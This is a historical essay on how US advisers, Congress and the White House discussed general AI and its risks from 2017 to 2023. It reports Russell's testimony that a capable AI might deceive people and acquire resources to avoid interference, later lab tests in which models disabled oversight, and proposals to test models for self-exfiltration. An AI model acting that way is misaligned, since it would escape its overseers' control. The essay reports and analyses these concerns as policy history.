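JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the government on defence since 1960. The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering asked it to explain recent advances in AI and how they might or might not lead to general AI, and to suggest what basic research the Pentagon should support. The group used only unclassified briefings. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) drew public attention to the study that January.

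JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) defines general AI in more than one way. The summary calls it a small field of research that seeks to build machines able to do "any task that a human might do", which, taken literally, includes physical work. The main text limits it to any intellectual task, in words quoted from Wikipedia. JASON also described such machines as able to sustain long-term goals and intentions, which the White House had not required. A system that could answer any question as well as an expert but never pursued its own aims would meet the White House definition and possibly not JASON's.

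The difference matters because JASON's reassurance depended heavily on whether machines could set their own goals. JASON noted that Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned of a threat to humanity, and answered that to most computer scientists such claims "seem at best uninformed". It said the warnings came from predictions about general AI, a small research area that was better known than its results justified. Recent successes had come from deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, and JASON saw "no present signs" of a similar revolution in general AI. It also discussed weapons with some autonomy, such as a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a password and shoot anyone who got it wrong. JASON said these weapons were not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals.

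JASON's evidence supports the view that general AI was not close in 2017. It does not settle whether general AI would be dangerous if someone built it, and JASON made little attempt to argue that point. Hawking had warned about the development of full AI, so a lack of recent progress answered only people who thought the danger was immediate. JASON also mentioned that deep learning had beaten people at Go, a game that many had believed would require something like general intelligence, but did not treat this as a sign that general AI was closer.

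JASON was more worried about existing AI. It judged deep learning weak on reliability, accountability and resistance to attack, all of which matter in weapons. Neural networks can fail in ways that people have very little intuition for, and engineers had no established practice for dealing with this. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* omitted most of these concerns from its headline, but quoted JASON's judgment that human-like AI was "at most a small part" of what mattered to the Pentagon. JASON still considered it self-evident that general AI would be important to defence if it ever advanced significantly.

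### The FUTURE of AI Act

The White House definition soon appeared in a bill. In 2017 Axios' *Senator wants administration to reckon with A.I* reported that Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, was circulating a draft that could give AI its first definition in federal law. Congress had used the term in the 2003 nanotechnology act without defining it. Cantwell introduced the FUTURE (Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution) of AI Act on 12 December 2017 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat.

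The definition of general AI in the U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* follows the White House wording almost phrase by phrase, except at the end.

| Part of the definition | White House report, 2016 | Senate bill, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening verb | "refers to" | "means" |
| Kind of thing | "a notional future AI system" | The same, with "artificial intelligence" spelled out |
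| What it does | "exhibits apparently intelligent behavior" | The same |
| How well | "at least as advanced as a person" | The same |
| At what | "across the full range of cognitive tasks" | "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors" |

The drafters almost certainly worked from the White House report. Their definition of narrow AI gives the same four examples in the same order: strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. Three of the five parts of their broader definition of AI closely match a scheme that the council had taken from a textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who warned senators about extinction in 2023.

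The new ending makes the definition stricter. A machine that surpassed every scientist and engineer but could not comfort a friend or get along with colleagues would meet the White House definition but not the bill's. Such a machine could still transform the economy or escape human control, so the added words would exclude some of the systems that worried Critch and Bostrom. Emotional behaviour is also harder to test than cognitive skill, though "apparently" suggests that a convincing imitation would be enough. Dropping "full" may loosen the definition slightly. The bill let its advisory committee revise the definitions, so this wording was not necessarily final.

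The definitions in both documents also leave a gap between narrow and general AI. A system that could write, translate and program, but fell short of a person in other ways, would fit neither well. Brockman had described such systems a year earlier, and they became the most important kind of AI within a few years.

The bill told the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee with 19 voting members: six from industry, six from civil society, five from research and two from labour organisations. The committee would have 540 days to report and could accept private donations for up to half of its spending. It was to advise on the development of both general and narrow AI, on topics such as competitiveness, jobs, education, bias and rural communities. The bill would have defined general AI without asking the committee to consider loss of control or catastrophic risk, although the committee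 could add topics of its own. The sponsors' announcement, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017), published by Sen. Maria Cantwell's office, also concentrated on workers, privacy, innovation and bias.

Mondaq's legal commentary *Everything Is Not Terminator* called the distinction between narrow and general AI "nice but unnecessary", since the bill itself described general AI as notional. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, where it died, according to LegiScan's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017). The distinction came up again in June 2018, when two House subcommittees held a hearing, to which OpenAI sent a witness, partly to learn how narrow and general intelligence differ, according to the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

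## 2018 to 2022: OpenAI's testimony and the National Security Commission on AI

In June 2018 Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a House hearing that general AI might arrive much sooner than most people expected. Federal bodies mostly did not adopt this view. Over the next four years the Government Accountability Office and the National Security Commission on AI described general AI as decades away, and the Office of Management and Budget limited its AI guidance to narrow systems. In December 2022 Congress passed a law on threats to human civilisation that did not mention AI.

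### The hearing of 26 June 2018

Two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held the hearing. According to the committee's printed record, Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired one of them, began with general AI, which she defined as "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks". Her definition was close to the White House's 2016 wording but left out the requirement to be at least as advanced as a person. Taken literally, it would include a machine that did many things badly. She went on to talk about machines with human intelligence, so she probably meant intelligence at the human level.

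Comstock said such systems were decades away. She quoted Elon Musk, who had called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation and a much greater danger than North Korea, and asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made. She thought this sounded far-fetched but noted that scientists were discussing it. Her constituents were more concerned about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs. The AI bills she mentioned were about preparing workers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.

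Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, had led its 2018 assessment, *Artificial Intelligence: Emerging Opportunities, Challenges, and Implications*. He began by distinguishing narrow AI, such as tax preparation software, face recognition and programs that sort images, from general AI, which would match or possibly exceed human intelligence. He said general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved "for decades if at all". By adding "if at all", he expressed more doubt than the White House had in anything it wrote in 2016.

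Persons spent the rest of his statement on narrow AI. He wanted better data on which jobs were disappearing, research on systems that can explain their decisions, and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test products under an agency's supervision. His office drew on experts who had met about a year earlier, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, complained later in the hearing that their opinions were already a little dated.

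Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University who also worked for Google, spoke for AI4ALL, a non-profit that introduces high school students from under-represented groups to AI research. She argued for "human-centered AI", meaning that researchers should learn from neuroscience and the social sciences, build tools that help workers instead of replacing them, and take responsibility for the effects. Her own doomsday scenario was waking up in 20 years to find the technology's leaders no more diverse than in 2018. Biased systems might then recognise white men's faces best or turn down loan applicants unfairly. These problems already existed, so her argument did not depend on forecasts about general AI.

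### Brockman's argument from computing power

In November 2016, Brockman had told senators that general AI in the strong sense could be ten to a hundred years away. In his written statement for the House, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he used the definition from OpenAI's charter, which describes general AI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave starting companies and writing books as examples of such work. He told the members that it could also include cleaning up disaster sites, whereas the White House definition had covered only mental tasks.

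Brockman disagreed with the auditors partly because he saw narrow and general AI as ends of a spectrum. The White House had described a chasm between them in 2016, and Persons treated general AI as something that might never exist. Brockman explained that programmers used to write a separate program for each problem, but by 2018 nearly all progress came from a single technique, the artificial neural network, which could learn to recognise speech or images depending on the data it received. Researchers trying to solve harder problems had ended up with more general systems, and if that continued, general AI might not need a separate breakthrough.

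He then went through the three things an AI system needs: algorithms, data and computing power. Data was becoming less of a limit, because systems could learn from unlabelled text or from simulations. OpenAI had just trained a language model (the first GPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT) on 7,000 books. OpenAI had also found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, would have produced a 12-fold increase.

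The figures are consistent with each other. A 300,000-fold increase takes slightly more than 18 doublings, or a little over five years at 3.5 months each. Moore's law, which Brockman gave as one doubling every 18 months, would produce a 12-fold increase in about the same time. His "past six years" was therefore loose, since six full years of doubling every 3.5 months would have given an increase of about 1.5 million-fold.

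Ordinary hardware progress thus explains a factor of about 12, which leaves a factor of 25,000 to explain. Brockman credited methods for training one system on many computers at once. The cost of using more computers will eventually limit the trend, but he expected it to last at least another five years. He said that OpenAI was following more than 45 startups building new AI hardware.

Later measurements showed slower growth. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who had data on many more models than OpenAI had used, estimated that training computation had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Over five years the difference is very large:

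| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (Moore's law, as Brockman gave it) | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 6 months (later estimate) | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 3.5 months (OpenAI's 2018 figure) | 17 | 145,000-fold |

Brockman had therefore taken an unusually fast period and projected it forward. But his main point holds at the slower rate, which was still far above Moore's law, and companies did keep building much larger models. His argument was weaker when it moved from computing power to intelligence, because nobody in 2018 had a reliable way to predict how able a system would be from the computing power used to build it. Brockman said that nobody knew whether more computation and better algorithms would be enough for general AI, and concluded only that "we can't confidently rule it out".

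He said the core danger of general AI was that it could change the world very quickly, and gave three ways this might happen:

- Machines pursue goals that their operators specified badly.
- Malicious people subvert systems already in use.
- The economy grows out of control for its own sake, without improving people's lives.

The first is a form of loss of control and the second is a form of misuse. The third is less familiar and could happen even if every machine did what its owner wanted. Brockman added in his written statement that a military arms race could push governments to deploy general AI before they had checked that it was safe. In 1997, Gubrud, the physicist who first used the term, had feared a similar pressure.

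Brockman recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution". He mainly asked the government to invest in measurement, to find out where the field was, how quickly it was moving and what obstacles remained. He thought this was also a practical way to start cooperating internationally, because teams doing the work in different countries would want to compare methods. He had made much the same request in 2016, but now he had a number to show what measurement could reveal.

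### How members took it up

Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, the senior Democrat on Comstock's subcommittee, noticed the disagreement and asked Brockman what the auditors had missed. Brockman said he did not know their report well enough to comment, although his written statement mentioned that OpenAI had taken part in the study. He repeated his figures and said that for the next five years, while hardware kept improving, "we're in a fog". Persons answered that many experts were mildly sceptical because human intelligence is hard to imitate and nobody has properly defined it. This was a fair reason for caution, but he did not address Brockman's numbers, and Lipinski moved on to jobs.

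Other members moved on just as quickly. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked how seriously to take the doomsday predictions. Brockman compared general AI with the internet, whose designers had left out security and spent decades trying to repair the damage. Persons advised against letting science fiction set the agenda. Veasey then asked about malicious uses. Elizabeth Esty, a Connecticut Democrat, said general AI was the real issue for her and that Brockman's figures made Moore's law look puny, but then asked about diversity and whether the country needed centres for AI ethics.

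Dana Rohrabacher, the California Republican who had mocked citizens' panels in 2003, asked whether the witnesses were describing "robots here or a box that thinks". He feared that machines would take the dignity of work from people with few skills. Other questions were about education, the electricity grid, espionage and the President's proposed space force.

Foster, a physicist before he entered Congress, engaged most closely with the argument about computing power. He had used neural networks to classify particle collisions in the 1990s, and during a government shutdown he had downloaded Google's machine learning software and worked through part of the tutorial. He said the algorithms had not changed much, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap even without new ideas. To give Congress more technical expertise, Foster wanted to revive the Office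 of Technology Assessment, a body of expert advisers that Congress had stopped funding in the 1990s. When he asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical capacity, nobody said it did.

Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether AI needed a new agency. Brockman said existing agencies could do the job, and he was encouraged that members were thinking of giving some of it to NIST. He suggested that agencies set up standard test environments for robots and run public competitions on problems they wanted solved, as a Pentagon technology office had done with satellite images. OpenAI warned Congress about a technology that might transform the world and asked for better information about it, without seeking new restrictions.

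Randy Weber, a Texas Republican who chaired the other subcommittee, asked for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in a really bad spot, and all three witnesses said yes. Brockman's answer does not contradict his written statement but is in some tension with it, because he had written that a more adversarial climate made a good outcome less likely. Several members had already brought up Chinese and European spending on AI, so the argument about competition was easier for them to use than the one about safety.

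### Definitions for the Pentagon and the regulators

Seven weeks later, on 13 August 2018, the annual defence policy law for the 2019 budget year gave AI a definition in statute. Congress listed five kinds of artificial intelligence:

- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learn from experience;
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or physical action;
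- systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
- techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task;
- systems designed to act rationally, including software agents and robots.

The list resembles the definition of AI in Senator Cantwell's 2017 bill, but Congress left out that bill's separate definitions of narrow and general AI. A general AI would fall under nearly every item on the new list, but the list also covers much simpler software, such as a spam filter that learns from examples, which qualifies under the first item. Officials who wanted to treat general AI differently would therefore have to define it themselves.

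In February 2019 President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation for the President, to tell agencies how to approach the regulation of AI in the private sector. OMB published a draft in January 2020 and invited public comment through its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020). The draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), adopted the statutory definition of AI but limited the guidance to narrow AI. Russell Vought, OMB's acting director, put "strong" or "general" AI "beyond the scope of this Memorandum" and called it more theoretical.

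Vought's draft described general AI as a system that might be conscious, or that could perform at or above the human level across many fields, or that could improve its own general abilities to human level or beyond. The White House had avoided the question of consciousness in 2016 by looking only at behaviour. Bringing it back made general AI sound more remote, although the other two descriptions did not involve consciousness.

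The final version of the *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (M-21-06) was issued on 17 November 2020. It dropped the sentence that excluded general AI, but Vought still wrote that the memorandum focused on narrow AI, which performs "domain-specific or specialized tasks". The change made little practical difference. Agencies with power over AI applications had until 17 May 2021 to submit plans that followed the guidance, which included no request to consider general AI.

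The distinction was already harder to apply by then. In May 2020, between the two versions, OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that could answer questions, write essays and produce simple computer code without separate training for each. GPT-3 was not specialised in Vought's sense, but it was far from matching a person at everything.

Vought's overall message was that agencies should not hold AI to an impossibly high standard or regulate it before showing a need. But a technical appendix to the final memorandum raises a concern familiar from the debate about general AI, that an AI system's pursuit of its defined goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent". It also says that for higher-risk applications, agencies should consider what "capability control methods" exist if a system fails. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*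 for ways of limiting what a very powerful AI can do. The overlap may be a coincidence, but the appendix shows that officials could discuss badly specified goals without accepting any forecast about general AI.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The defence law that defined AI also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress asked the commission to recommend ways to advance the development of AI for national security, according to its *Final Report*. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it (The Washington Times, 2021). Three of the 15 members had testified with Brockman at the 2016 Senate hearing: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the computer scientist Andrew Moore and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

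The commissioners unanimously approved the report and submitted it on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). The report was mainly about competition with China. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* described America as "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

The draft that NSCAI released in January 2021 covers general AI in one paragraph of a background chapter on the technology, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The commissioners explained that existing systems had deep but narrow skills, whereas people learn without labelled examples, carry a skill from one task to another and reason with common sense. They wrote that "some researchers" used the phrase AGI for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise. Their account was looser than the White House's in 2016 or Brockman's in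 2018 because it did not set a threshold such as human-level performance.

The draft mentions a debate over whether general AI would need specific breakthroughs or whether the field would push systems towards more general skills, one dimension at a time. Persons and Brockman had differed on roughly this point, and the commissioners took no side. They wrote that more general AI would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, and that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". Yet they thought the United States "should not shy away" from studying more human-like systems and trying to build them.

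In 2016, the White House had recommended long-term research and tracking milestones in case general AI approached. The commission went further in one respect by presenting more human-like AI as a national goal. Its paragraph does not mention the possibility that people might lose control of such systems, although members of both chambers of Congress had raised it at hearings.

The commissioners gave no source for their forecast of "decades away". For the statement that some companies were pursuing more general AI, they cited only two online articles listing them. They had given good reason to doubt their own date two pages earlier, where they called forecasting AI difficult and pointed out that few people five years before would have predicted programs that write almost like a person. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the corresponding chapter of the final report, keeps the heading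 and opening sentence.

One paragraph may understate the interest in general AI inside the commission. Several of its former staff later worked at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues recalled in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (2024) that many of their team had been tracking AGI since the commission's early days. AGI had become a fashionable subject in Washington by 2024, so hindsight may have affected their memory. Their account is still plausible, because staff who studied the most advanced AI laboratories would have known that OpenAI was trying to build general AI.

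### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In June 2022, Senators Portman and Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a bill about catastrophes in general, although both knew about AI. Peters had taken part in the 2016 Senate hearing, and Portman had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. The bill became law on 23 December.

The law lists severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden changes in the climate. AI falls under the last item, "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". This wording is broad enough to cover both of the main worries about AI. A terrorist who used a model to design a virus would be an intentional threat, and a system that escaped its developers' control could be an accidental one. Because the law covers development as well as use, a disaster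 inside a laboratory would count even if the company had never released the system.

The law is broad enough that the Department of Homeland Security does not have to look at AI in particular, just as the 2003 nanotechnology law did not require anyone to look at superhuman machines. The department could concentrate on engineered viruses and say it had covered emerging technologies. But the law requires more of officials than the 2003 law did. They must give Congress experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, analyse the most worrying threats separately, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. Officials would find it hard to leave AI out of those estimates once experts considered it a serious threat.

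OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three weeks before the bill became law, and the public debate about AI changed within months. RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024. It analysed AI alongside the five threats that the law lists by name, and warned that AI could make other threats, including pandemics and nuclear war, more dangerous.

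## 2023: extinction warnings reach the Senate and the White House

In the spring of 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, organised an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Fortune (2023) described the letter as a response to GPT-4. In May Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much of the early work on neural networks, left Google and warned about where the technology was heading. According to Russell, Hinton had once thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and now said 5 to 20. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The White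 House had concluded in 2016 that such fears should have little effect on policy. By the end of October 2023 a Senate chairman had raised human extinction in an opening statement, and the President had ordered the developers of the largest models to report to the government.

### The hearing of 16 May

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard three witnesses in May: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, began by playing a recording of an imitation of his voice. Voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written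 the words.

Blumenthal raised extinction by reading Altman one of his past statements, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The senator then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman responded about jobs, describing GPT-4 as a tool that does tasks and saying he expected better work to replace the work it automated. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and doubted that it was unemployment. When Blumenthal asked again, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

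Altman was more direct about AGI when Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what a licensing scheme would be for. He said that existing models did not need one, but that the industry was heading towards AGI, which governments should treat as seriously as other very powerful technologies. He did not know how long reaching AGI would take, though he later said it was "maybe not super far". He also recalled that when he and others founded OpenAI in 2015, few people would discuss whether AGI was possible.

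John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed:

- a new agency that would license any AI development above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away;
- safety tests that a model must pass before release, including whether it can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself out of its developer's computers;
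- audits by independent experts.

This was a large change for OpenAI. In 2018 Greg Brockman had told the House that existing agencies could do the job and had mainly asked for better measurement. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman where the law should draw the line, Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computing power used to build a model. He preferred to test what the model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents, but admitted this would be harder. Smaller companies and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

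Marcus also wanted an agency, but he disagreed about AGI. He thought it was not close "despite all of the media hype", and said it might arrive in 50 years and would then replace a large share of human jobs. His more urgent concern was unreliable systems that companies had already released to enormous numbers of people. One chatbot had generated a false claim that a law professor had committed sexual harassment, with a citation to a newspaper article that did not exist. Another seemed to have contributed to a person's suicide. He was also frightened by Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a model use the internet and write code with little supervision. He asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an international AI safety research body modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

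Montgomery did not discuss AGI. IBM wanted "precision regulation", which would set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. A bank that used AI to decide on loans, for example, would have to test it for bias. She opposed a new agency when Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her, but later told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a need for one.

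### How senators took the licensing proposal

Graham was the keenest on licensing. He said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, and he wanted an agency that could put an AI company out of business. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, summed up the companies' message as "stop me before I innovate again" and said he could not remember any companies pleading for regulation before.

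Others were warier. Blumenthal said that Congress could create ten agencies and the companies would outmanoeuvre them unless they had money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought that agencies usually serve the industries they regulate, and he preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus warned that a licence might be so burdensome that only the big companies could comply. The strict rules Altman had requested for his own company could therefore also have protected it from competitors. The lighter rules he suggested for small developers would reduce this problem but not remove it.

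Hawley also asked about the March letter, which he took to be a call for a six-month halt to all AI development. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected him, saying that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and had about 27,000 signatures. Marcus now wanted to hold back wide release more than research. Altman opposed a pause for a set period and wanted to require models to pass safety standards instead. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Booker said "Nobody's pausing", and Blumenthal feared that foreign adversaries would move ahead.

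The hearing lasted two hours and fifty-four minutes but spent little time on loss of control. Kennedy came close when he asked witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, but that would be misuse rather than loss of control. Hawley listed the dangers he had heard about as lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour and opinions, and damaged elections. Marcus remarked late in the hearing that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate but asked for time on later ones too. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had tried to widen the agenda with a memorandum it submitted the day before, which the Senate Judiciary Committee printed.

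### A sentence in the research plan

A week later, on 23 May, the White House published an update of the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which sets priorities for federal research. The National Science and Technology Council, which had defined general AI in 2016, produced the update. In the section on safety and security, the council listed existential risk from the development of artificial general intelligence, through self-modifying AI or other means, among the remaining long-term risks.

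The council's position had changed less than the wording suggests. In the first version of the plan, in 2016, it had already asked for research on software that rewrites itself. In 2023 it attached the phrase "existential risk" to that problem and treated the danger as something to plan research around. The sentence was one of many in a plan that also covered fairness, privacy and the workforce, and it did not require companies to do anything. But an official list of research priorities now included extinction risk, so an agency that wanted to fund work on it could cite the President's plan.

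### The hearing of 25 July

By July the chairman, Blumenthal, was raising extinction in his opening statement (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He said the word he kept hearing from the public was "scary", and that people's attention was held by the image of a machine out of control that copied itself or created viruses. He told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced those fears, including "potentially even human extinction". He now favoured an agency that would research countermeasures itself, for example against an AI system that resisted attempts to turn it off.

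Four days earlier, seven companies had made eight voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal praised President Biden for acting but called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable. Russell made the same complaint in writing, saying the companies had promised only to give significant attention to the worst behaviours.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, grouped the risks of AI by when they might arise. Bias and misinformation were already here, and truly autonomous models might threaten humanity in the long term. He focused on the medium term, when models might help people misuse biology. He said some steps in making a biological weapon cannot be learned from Google or a textbook, which protects the public. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing how much models could help, and found that they could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely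 and unreliably". If the trend continued, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years.

Senators had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had briefed officials privately and gave the hearing no data. The forecast was also extrapolated from a short period. It has held up moderately well. By 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices, though this does not show that the models could supply every step.

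Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models stored on companies' servers. He also asked it to require new models to pass safety tests, some run by outside experts, before release, and to fund research on testing, because developers often discovered bad behaviour only after releasing a model. He argued that keeping chips from rivals would give the United States time to impose strict rules on its own companies. This argument made safety easier to defend to senators who worried about China, but it made the case for regulation depend on an American lead.

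Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, whose research had helped to create modern neural networks, said that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. ChatGPT had surprised them, and they now thought human-level AI could be a few years or a few decades away. He worried most that it might arrive within five years, which would leave too little time to prepare. He said harm might come from malicious people or from a system that developed strategies at odds with human values.

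Bengio told senators that the danger depends on four things: who has access to a system, how well its aims match human ones, how capable it is, and how much it can affect, directly or through people. He said governments could reduce the risk by acting on any of them. He wanted licences for developers and a large international programme of safety research, with at least as much funding as the world spends on making AI more capable. He also wanted research on defences against rogue AI, because no regulation would be perfect. He proposed doing that work in secure laboratories overseen by several countries, to avoid setting off an arms race. When Blumenthal asked for a quick remedy, Bengio suggested that governments stop companies from releasing more large models for anyone to download and modify.

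Despite his opening, Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic belonged to Google, and Amodei agreed that press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent sounded broadly right. Hawley's "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were in effect governments. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake videos of candidates and scams that imitate a granddaughter's voice. Existential risk still got a fuller hearing than in May. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strict regulation, commended both senators and witnesses for their substantive discussion of it.

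### Russell's argument about general-purpose AI

Russell gave the year's most complete argument for taking extinction seriously. He began by defining a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. This definition does not require consciousness. A chess program beats a person because it is better at chess, whether or not it is aware of playing. General-purpose AI, his preferred name for AGI, would match or exceed people in every relevant dimension.

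He then explained why companies would keep trying to build it. If general-purpose AI could do all human work cheaply, it might give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which would multiply world output about tenfold. He put the present value of this gain at $14 quadrillion, roughly 15 years of the extra output. He compared it to a magnet that pulls harder as researchers get closer. One investor had counted $20 billion raised by eight organisations in the first three months of 2023 specifically to develop AGI, about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same period.

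Russell did not think that language models were AGI, or that more data and computing power would be enough to make them so. The models of 2023 had no lasting memory and could not think for long before answering. They made mistakes adding long numbers even after seeing millions of examples. Nobody had any idea how a language model could do something like build the observatory that people had used to detect gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. He listed three missing breakthroughs: a consistent internal picture of the world, learning that builds on itself, and planning over long periods. Developers have since removed some of these limits, most obviously by training models to reason at length before they answer.

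Russell gave no date of his own for AGI. He told senators about Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who declared on 11 September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it was far better to prepare now and find there was time to spare than to prepare too late. This part of his case requires only a real chance that AGI is near and that safety research will take a long time.

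The danger came from the objectives engineers give machines. These are usually fixed, and if one is badly specified, a more capable machine does more damage in pursuing it. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. Social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks may have learned to make users more extreme, because extreme users are easier to predict. A much more intelligent system could anticipate that people would interfere, and so deceive them and acquire resources. It would not need a body to do this, because software can already send email, buy goods, order DNA and hire people.

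Language models added a further difficulty, because nobody chooses their objectives. They learn by imitating human writing, so they may acquire the goals people have when they write, such as persuading, selling or winning affection. Russell's example was "Sydney", a version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages telling a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Engineers could not look inside a model to find out what goals it had.

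Russell said that models might have goals, and thought those goals might contradict one another from one conversation to the next. A system with such inconsistent goals could harm many people, but it would be badly suited to a sustained effort to escape human control. The later laboratory tests in which models disabled their oversight give firmer support to the King Midas part of the argument, in which people supply the objective.

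Russell admitted that nobody could write a rule that would ban only the systems that might cause extinction, so he proposed banning behaviour that would be unacceptable in any system, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming people or helping terrorists make weapons. Developers would have to withdraw a product that broke the rules, and build in a way to shut down every copy of it. He also wanted a new agency and licences for developers, noting that a restaurant needs about ten permits to open and that sandwiches were far more regulated than AI. To stop people who ignored the law, he suggested that computer chips could eventually be designed to run only software with proof that it was safe, which would be practical because so few factories make advanced chips.

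That September, Blumenthal and Hawley turned some of this into a legislative framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Congress did not enact it.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The text fills 36 pages of the official journal, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defines 33 terms, from "agency" to "watermarking", and AGI is not one of them. The concern about losing control entered through the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". A model had to meet all of these conditions:

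- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by letting it learn from material that people had not labelled;
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network;
- it was useful in a wide range of contexts;
- it was very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

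The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems; and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The first two are forms of misuse, and the third is a form of loss of control. The definition still covered a model if its developer added safeguards, because it was based on what the model could do without them.

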